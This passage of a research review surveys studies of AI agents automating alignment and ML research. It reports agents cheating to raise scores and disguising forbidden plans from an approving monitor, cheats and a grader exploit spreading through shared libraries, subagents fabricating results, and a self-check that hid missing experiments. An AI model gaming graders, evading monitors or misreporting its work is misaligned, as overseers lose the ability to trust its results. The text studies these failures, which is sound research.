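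The agents needed several benchmarks to find methods that transferred to others. When a team working on prompt injection could see only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there and 69% on another, but closed only 2% on a third and worsened results on a fourth. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each of which saw a different benchmark. On average, the winning methods barely improved results on benchmarks the teams had not seen. The people who chose and checked the benchmarks therefore deserve part of the credit for the main results.

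The researchers also had to anticipate shortcuts to a high score. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0%, but the researchers' checks rejected it because it also refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions rejected in this run, 69 failed for this reason. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6%. Without the check on refusals, an agent choosing by score would have picked the 48.0% version, even though some of its gain in safety came from being less useful.

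The first study's production trial used a method that agents had developed on small models, whereas Chen and colleagues let an agent work directly on a production model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because it was optimising for that audit. The agent could choose only the data, not the training method.

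### Why directions helped in one study and not the other

Giving each agent a different direction greatly improved the results in April but made no clear difference in August. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each started from one human proposal and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, they compared teams with no human proposal, teams with one, and teams whose five agents each had a different one. The teams with no proposal did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

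The two studies tested different kinds of guidance. The April directions gave each agent an area in which to find its own idea. The August proposals were complete methods, and agents had to implement one faithfully before changing it. Specific ideas had also hurt when Wen and colleagues tried them in April, even though Claude wrote them. The results are compatible with the view that a broad direction is useful and a detailed plan is not.

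Diversity also lasted longer in April than in August. In the August jailbreak test, teams with five different proposals started with more diversity (an entropy of 1.9 bits) than teams that shared one proposal (1.5 bits). This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, out of a maximum of 3. The agents could drop a human proposal once another method clearly did better, and all of them could see which methods ranked highest.

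Losing diversity may also have done less harm on the August problems. For several failures, the literature already contained a strong approach, and almost every agent adopted it. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not do better. Weak-to-strong supervision had no comparably strong approach, since the best known method reached only 0.23, so a team that settled early on one family of methods risked missing a larger improvement.

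The agents' first choices were still not always the best available. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated as surprising, the best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In the Petri audit, however, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy.

The April difference may also have been partly luck, because it comes from only two teams, or the newer model, Opus 4.8, may have needed less help. The August agents also began with a literature survey. The simplest way to choose between these explanations would be to give vague directions to agents in the August set-up, which nobody has done yet.

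### Cheating and copying

After the August runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 cases (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, as in the April study. In ten, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved the code. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, ranked among the top three methods for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

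This rate counts only the cheating that the monitor could recognise. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its intentions in its reasoning, but cautions that future models may not. The rate also depends on what the rules count as cheating. The same code can be good research if an agent reruns a method to measure how much the score varies, or cheating if it reruns the method to keep the highest score.

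The agents in both studies could read one another's results, which spreads good methods quickly. In a single run on sycophancy, removing the shared forum lowered the best score from 23% to 17%. But agents can also copy bad methods this way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat. Models differed in how often they copied cheats, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted one.

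Google DeepMind saw something similar in a team of 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems, according to Import AI (2026). The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

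## Running an open-ended project: Princeton's shadow evaluation

Anthropic's agents did well on alignment failures that a benchmark could score, but many research questions have no such benchmark. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, what evidence would support it and when to give up on an approach. A group led from Princeton University tested whether agents can do this by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers and having the papers' authors judge the results.

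### The AI Scientist and peer review

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024, was the first system to take a project from idea to finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that the system proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, and writes and reviews the manuscript. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

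Passing a workshop's review is weak evidence that a system chose good methods. Workshops usually ask for less than the main conference, and chance plays a large part even in main-conference decisions. NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down about half of the accepted papers. (The first figure is lower because the committees agreed on most of the rejections.)

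Reviewers also work mainly from the manuscript, so they may not notice when the code differs from what the text describes. A developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the acceptances. A system that picks its own question can pick one that suits a method it can already use.

### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. It carries out its own project and writes it up. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the result as they would a conference submission.

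The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. Their authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory). Each agent had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for GPUs, a virtual machine and full access to the web. It could start subagents, and it could ask one of them and three outside AI tools to review its drafts. The researchers originally set a deadline of five days, then extended it by one day.

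The first question came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It concerned the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour that can affect, for example, whether a model cheats during training. Training a model on cheerful text changes its weights, and the difference between the new and old weights can serve as a "cheerful" direction. The agent had to find out whether researchers could use such directions to break a persona into traits that they could measure and control. It had to provide a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test of their effect on behaviour it had not trained for.

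The second question, from a team at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, was about tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. A model that works well on one hospital's records may do badly at another, and the correct labels that would reveal this often arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data only look different, for example because the second hospital uses different units. The design also had to use some property specific to this kind of model.

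### The authors' verdicts

Both reviewers rejected the papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In TasteVal, the same model was almost as efficient as the best human expert. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the weaker results on TasteVal's "messy" tasks, which had no visible score.

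Some of the most serious criticisms were about the choice of measures and comparisons. The Personas agent measured how strongly a model expressed a trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this may be circular. If an agent trains a model on formal text and then counts formal words, the count will rise even if the model has only picked up some vocabulary. Africa also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instruction data, for the same reason that the team in the deception example needs a second copy trained on unrelated conversations.

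The TabPFN agent tested its alarm mostly on artificial changes it had made to real datasets. The alarm scored 0.76 on these and only 0.60 on real changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, considered it a copy or a fraction of earlier work.

### Settling too early

In pilot runs, agents had committed to an approach too soon, so the researchers told them to explore for a minimum time and blocked them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours. A subagent could lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient.

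The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some positive results and ignored the other two, so its exploration ended after five hours. The TabPFN agent made the opposite mistake and within 14 hours had rejected all six approaches it considered, on the basis of small experiments.

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose two of six ideas work, but a quick test detects a working idea only 30% of the time. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard both good ones 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the test were large enough to detect a working idea 80% of the time, this would happen only 4% of the time. The agents in the study also tended to start with their most ambitious hypothesis, so hasty rejections pushed them towards their weakest ideas.

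### Failing to backtrack

The TabPFN agent changed its goal with more than 100 hours left, enough time to start again with a new idea or a better test of an old one. It wrote a paper about a negative result, arguing that nothing inside the model could give a better alarm than methods that work for any model.

Nguyen called this step a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen's experience confirmed that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the experimental results were correct, but the agent wrongly concluded from a few failures that no signal could work. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed to find an answer.

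Both agents did backtrack on details by rerunning experiments and adding checks. They could have given a fresh subagent the original question without the history of failed attempts, but they rarely did. After the deadline extension, the Personas agent tried a new method in a nine-hour experiment, but when the method failed, it was too late to recover.

### Reviewing leniently and narrowing the claims

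The agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It was still too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviews were much more negative.

The AI reviews found many of the flaws that the experts later found. One described the Personas agent's traits as "hand-picked", the same word Africa used. But the reviews listed such problems next to many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When a review criticized an experiment's design, the agents usually added a caveat or weakened the claim instead of redesigning the experiment.

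The Personas paper shrank in this way. The agent set out to show that traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained for, but dropped this claim after one early test found no effect. Later it compared its method with steering, which changes a model's internal activity instead of its weights, and gave both the same training budget. Its method did no better, which overturned the paper's new main claim. The comparison was fair and the agent reported it honestly, but the paper was left with a set of measurements that had no clear use. Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

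### Leaving time and money unused

The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time and were told to use what was left. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours. Some agents stop far earlier. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen 3.7 Max wrote a hypothesis and a way to test it, then stopped after about 65 seconds without running anything.

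### What the agents did well

The agents handled all the engineering themselves, apart from one bug in OpenClaw that the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments, and the TabPFN agent worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

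The agents' reporting was also mostly reliable. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. When a second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. However, one agent saved an access token in its code repository, which is a security risk.

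Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. So the agents were weaker at testing methods properly and deciding what to do when those methods failed than at proposing them.

### How much two projects can show

The study covered only two questions and had no human control group. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time than the agents, so the study does not show that a researcher with six days would have done better. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers mainly objected to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran.

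The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. This probably influenced their reviews somewhat, since Africa complained in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. But Nguyen's main objection was to a logical error, which would be an error under any approach. The AI reviewers had no approach of their own to defend, and they made many of the same criticisms.

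Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the study, are sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that this could affect how they conduct the research. They published the reviews, and the logs for projects whose original paper was already public, so others can check their interpretation. Some of their coauthors attribute the agents' failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early beliefs.

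### Would a stricter scaffold help?

Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, thinks that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more constraining scaffold would easily fix some of the problems. Lu's comments appeared in an August 2026 *Nature* news report, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. Kapoor answered that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and was still improving the scaffold.

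Lu is probably right about the simpler failures. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for example, and a program could easily have checked their length. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the researchers to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory.

A second test suggests that the failures of judgment are harder to fix. The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenClaw. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, a program gave it a new review and restarted it. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. It moved between hypotheses for most of that time and began to test one at scale only when little money remained. It improved on the first run by finding a dataset with a real change in it, but its experiments were still too small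 and its paper had no new contribution.

Other developers are working on scaffolds specifically for backtracking. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SAGE, a system that uses the evidence from a failed experiment to generate several explanations and rank them. Its developers argue that existing agents settle on a single guess about the cause and then make small local changes. An agent that considers a bug, a small dataset and a false hypothesis as possible causes has less reason to abandon the hypothesis first.

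### ResearchArena

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found some of the same problems in a larger study from May 2026, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They introduced ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which an agent receives only a field, such as computer vision, and must find its own question. Three agents wrote 117 papers in 13 fields of computer science.

An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR (5.42). But this reviewer barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, rating accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average score fell for all three agents, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Two of the study's authors then examined each paper and its files by hand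 and concluded that none met the standard of a leading conference. They found three main failures.

| Share of papers with each failure | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: results or settings that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments too small to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that do not match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

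The second failure is the clearest case of poor method choice, and the one the Princeton agents shared. The third failure can begin with the plan. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per project, and often could not complete them. Codex planned about six and presented many of its papers as pilot studies. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old alternatives, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. More powerful GPUs did not improve Codex's average score.

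Fabrication was common in ResearchArena but absent from the Princeton agents' final papers. The Princeton agents used a newer model, had much larger budgets (ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each), and were explicitly told to check their subagents' work, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

### Newer models

Both studies used models that are no longer the best available. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good result would have to meet. The agents knew these conditions in advance, so they had less to choose than the Princeton agents, but in about half of the projects they still had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

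None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and consistency. One failed item was enough for a paper to fail. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and met 84% of the individual conditions for the research itself. It also graded all the papers, which may have helped its scores.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 runs, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or complete. In 34, it recognised a shortfall but did not go back to fix it, and in 21 it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

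In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but its program for launching experiments included only one size. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but based it on the first program's list instead of the original plan. The check showed all 41 listed experiments as complete, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews without noticing that four planned experiments were missing.

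## Ranking one's own proposed experiments: rTaste

The Princeton agents started with reasonable hypotheses, then dropped or ignored most of them. Nobody ran proper experiments on the discarded ideas, so one of them may have been better than the idea the agent kept. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by asking research agents to propose and rank several small experiments, then running all of them, including the lowest-ranked.

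### How the study works

Kanke took seven papers on natural language processing (computer methods for handling human language), which came out with code between 3 August and 24 September 2026. They were so new that agents could find little follow-up work to repeat. Six models worked on each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team. In a team, two copies of the model draft experiments, a third criticises them and a fourth settles the final five. Each run had five steps:

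1. The agent reads the paper and its code, searches the literature and proposes five experiments small enough to run within 45 minutes on one GPU.
2. For each experiment, it registers a hypothesis, a method and a threshold that the measured result has to pass.
3. Once it can no longer change the experiments, it estimates the probability that each will pass its threshold and ranks the five by how worth pursuing they are.
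4. A separate agent, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, writes and tests the code for each experiment without seeing the forecasts or the ranking. The final code then runs again on a new machine, with the earlier results deleted.
5. Three language models audit the code and results. They judge whether the experiment followed its plan and whether the evidence is valid, rate its research value from 0 to 3, and rank the five by value.

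An experiment counts as sound if most auditors accept both the code and the evidence, and as valuable if the median rating is 2 or 3. It counts as new if two other model judges search the literature and neither finds close earlier work.

With results for all five experiments, Kanke could check whether the agent's top-ranked experiment was better than a random pick, and better than the one the agent had written first, a default that requires no judgment. Proposing and running everything cost about $1,600, not counting the audits.

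### What the agents proposed

The agents proposed 415 experiments, and all but three ran successfully. Of the 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Three model reviewers decided what was obvious by estimating how many of ten researchers in the field would think of the same idea.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone) | The same (team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious, all runs | Passed its own threshold |
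|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 | 42 of 70 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 | 42 of 70 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 10 of 65 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 7 of 70 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 | 13 of 70 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 12 of 70 | 38% |

Most of the experiments were natural next steps. About two thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Kanke also had each model list ten follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched an idea on one of these lists. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

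Out of five experiments, teams produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single researchers did, but the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so there may be no real difference. A team run cost $23.93 on average and a single-researcher run $15.31. For every $100 spent, single researchers produced 13 such experiments and teams produced 11. The two smaller models gained most from working as a team, producing about one more such experiment out of five at little or no extra cost.

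### The agents' first choices

In 38% of runs, the agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it was ahead of the experiment the agent had written first by only 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

Agents gave their top rank to the first experiment they had written in 47% of runs. They also tended to write obvious ideas first. The first experiment matched one of the lists of obvious follow-ups in 61% of runs, and the fifth in 35%. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, although they saw the five experiments in random order. The agents may therefore have beaten a random pick largely because they and the auditors both prefer obvious experiments.

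### Why passing the threshold is a poor score

For one paper, four runs tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors damage the text it produces more than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three agents had set their threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their experiments passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and its experiment failed. If Kanke had scored agents by whether their predictions came true, the fourth would have scored lower because it had set itself a harder test.

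GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also usually set stricter tests, in which the lower end of a confidence interval had to pass the threshold. In the other models' tests, usually only the measured value had to pass. For example, a measured difference of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, passes a 5-point threshold if only the measured value counts, but fails if the lower end must pass. This helps explain why these two models, which proposed the most original experiments, passed their own thresholds least often among the larger models.

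An experiment that misses its threshold can also be informative. The reviewers found clear evidence about the hypothesis, mostly against it, in half of the sound experiments that failed. Among the sound experiments that passed, they found the evidence inconclusive in 20%.

Kanke scored the agents' probabilities separately, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the experiment passes, 0 if it fails). Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192. Using the pass rate from the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240.

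Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five registered plans, did about as well. The agents scored 0.006 lower, with an interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher. This may be partly because each plan had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so it already contained much of what its author knew.

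The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but it does not measure whether an experiment is worth running. An agent that proposed five experiments whose outcomes were already certain, and gave each outcome a probability of 99%, would get an almost perfect score and learn nothing.

### How reliable the labels are

All the quality labels come from language models. Two of the three auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also proposed experiments and wrote the code for them. Kanke tested the auditors by planting a defect in copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. This suggests that the auditors notice many serious errors, although ten is a small sample.

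The auditors agreed moderately about research value but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan, and one pair's agreement on the latter was barely better than chance. Of the two novelty judges, Claude Opus 5.5 classified 387 of the 415 experiments as distinct from earlier work, while GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 298 that way. The count of 194 good experiments could therefore change substantially with different judges.

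The auditors had also seen the results, whereas the agents ranked their experiments in advance. Ranking a sensible but risky experiment first would count against an agent if the evidence happened to be unclear, so even an excellent judge could not have picked the auditors' favourite every time. The agents also had little reason to rank carefully, because they knew that all five experiments would run.

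With only seven papers, the study could easily have missed a useful advantage, such as a first choice that beats the default by 10 points. The experiments were very small, with models of at most 8 billion parameters, and no human researchers did the same task. The results are better evidence about how agents choose small first tests than about how they would divide a laboratory's budget.

### Choices with a measured result

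Two other studies measure how well each option works instead of using model auditors. In *DataSense-Bench*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose training data for a small language model. Each agent had four hours to examine a large collection of examples, select five separate groups and rank them, without training anything. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on each group.

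The agents were only slightly better than chance at finding useful data. On a test of tool use, training on random examples gave 34.75% accuracy, and training on the groups that the six agents ranked first raised this by 0.35 to 1.78 points on average. On a test of computer terminal tasks, two of the ten agents did worse than random selection, and the best agent beat it by only 0.99 points. GPT-6 Astra ranked the best group first in all three of its tool-use runs, but in only one of its three terminal runs. With three runs per agent on each task, such differences could be luck.

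In both rTaste and DataSense-Bench, the ranking had no effect on which experiments ran. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the ranking did affect this. The agent had 24 hours on a GPU for each of 20 machine learning tasks. At every step it wrote 15 candidate programs but had time to run only one. Scores range from 0 for the worst result seen to 1 for the best published result.

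| How the agent chose which program to run | Average score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| A language model read the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 | 36% |
| The model also saw results from pilot experiments of up to five minutes | 0.729 | 60% |
| Oracle that ran all 15 and kept the best | 0.759 | 100% |

Both methods beat random selection by a statistically significant margin, and both took about 15 hours to match the score that random selection reached in 24. Pilot experiments used some of the 24 hours but made the choices much more accurate. In a separate test on pairs of programs, three leading models picked the better one 65–67% of the time by reading alone. With five minutes of pilot experiments, the figure rose to 79%.

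### Predicting which of two ideas will score higher

Published papers contain thousands of comparisons between methods, so researchers can test prediction without running new experiments. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked language models which idea had done better on more benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair was published after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

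The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 52% before this training. To guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to change its answer when the options swap places, they counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25% under this rule, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained model's result as no better than guessing.

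Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs in their own fields, with five experts on each pair. The trained system got 29 pairs right (64.4%), and the experts' majority vote got 22 (48.9%). Using only the most accurate expert on each topic would have given 27. The experts spent about nine minutes per pair, so this comparison tests their quick impressions more than their considered judgment.

A later study suggests that some of this skill is specific to a field. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards in natural language processing. After training on most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The smaller model lost this lead on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting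 the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both of these scores are above the 25% expected from guessing in both orders.

Models can also predict well by relying on what usually works and making little use of the details of the case. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) described an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it, then asked models and human researchers which recipe would do best. The leading models were right about 76% of the time, while the ten human researchers averaged 51% and the best of them scored 66%.

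The researchers then kept the three recipes the same and changed only the dataset. When this changed which recipe won, the models' accuracy fell to 46–50%. A model that ignored the dataset would score about the same, because it would give the same answer both times and be right at most once. Such a model has learned a good default, which helps on ordinary problems but fails on the unusual ones where a researcher most needs advice.

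Even modestly accurate predictions can save an agent time if it checks them. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language models picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time after reading a report on the data. An agent that used these predictions to choose programs, then ran them to check, reached good solutions six times as fast as agents that relied on execution alone.

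### Ideas that looked better than they performed

Predicting the winner of a published comparison is different from judging a new idea. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether that advantage would last once somebody carried out the ideas.

Forty-three recruited researchers each received a random idea within their preferred topics, without being told its source. A system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then reviewed the projects and scored them from 1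 to 10.

| Criterion | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every criterion. Their final scores were slightly lower, but with 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

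Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work. Once they saw experiments, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. In six of the model's projects, researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, but leaving these projects out did not change the conclusions.

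The way the system selected its ideas may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked candidates in a tournament. A ranking based on written descriptions can favour ideas that read well, much as an AutoML search favours pipelines that scored well on the validation data by chance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the ideas were limited to new ways of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. But the experts' judgments were also unreliable, since scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, and the model's more exciting ideas tended to seem less exciting after execution.

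Wen and colleagues tested their predictor on unpublished projects from this study, pairing each idea with the method it was meant to improve on. The predictor was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). This result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how much such a predictor would help select new ideas.

### Why good predictions can lead to poor choices

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still miss the best option. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the results of past experiments and asked it to predict the gain from new ones, then to choose three experiments out of 16. In four of the five research settings for which it had past results, the model both predicted and chose better than a simple method based on the most similar past experiments.

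In the fifth, which involved making a language model run faster, the model choosing the experiments had an average error of 1.34 tokens per second, compared with 13.18 for the simple method. But the best of its three choices fell short of the best available by an average of 2.53 tokens per second, compared with 1.62 for the simple method. Average error counts every experiment equally, while choosing well depends on telling the top few apart. Claude Opus had a similar problem in DataSense-Bench's tool-use task. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured order, where 1 is perfect, but it never put the best group first.

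*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training a model to generate better research ideas by rewarding it for how well the ideas worked. The average idea improved, but the best one did not. A research team can discard its weak ideas, so it gains little from a better average unless the best idea improves too.

The choice of experiment also depends on what the team would learn. In the deception example, one experiment might test whether training on honest conversations changes the model's answers at all. The team could be 95% sure that it will, and the result wouldn't change its plans. Another might test whether the model stays honest when it has no reason to expect that its answers will be checked. The team might give this a 40% chance of success, but either result would help it decide whether to keep the training method. An agent could estimate both probabilities correctly and still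 choose badly by ranking the experiments by likelihood of success.

The rTaste agents showed this tendency. Their first choices passed the threshold in 47% of runs and their last choices in 29%, even though they had been told that an experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance.

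## Judging proposals and spotting flawed designs: TASTE and Tampered ML

Language models produced the quality labels in rTaste, and a laboratory that automates research would probably also use models to decide which proposals deserve computing time. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models make such judgments. TASTE (Baig and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell the design of a published experiment from a copy with one planted flaw.

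### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

TASTE's labels are opinions, so most of the work went into finding opinions that other experts share. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark in five steps:

1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted them. In one, a team's benchmark for prompt injection shows strong defences while new attacks keep succeeding in real use, and the team asks what research would help. The researchers added some questions of their own and kept 45.
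2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question. Automatic graders and an agent cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.
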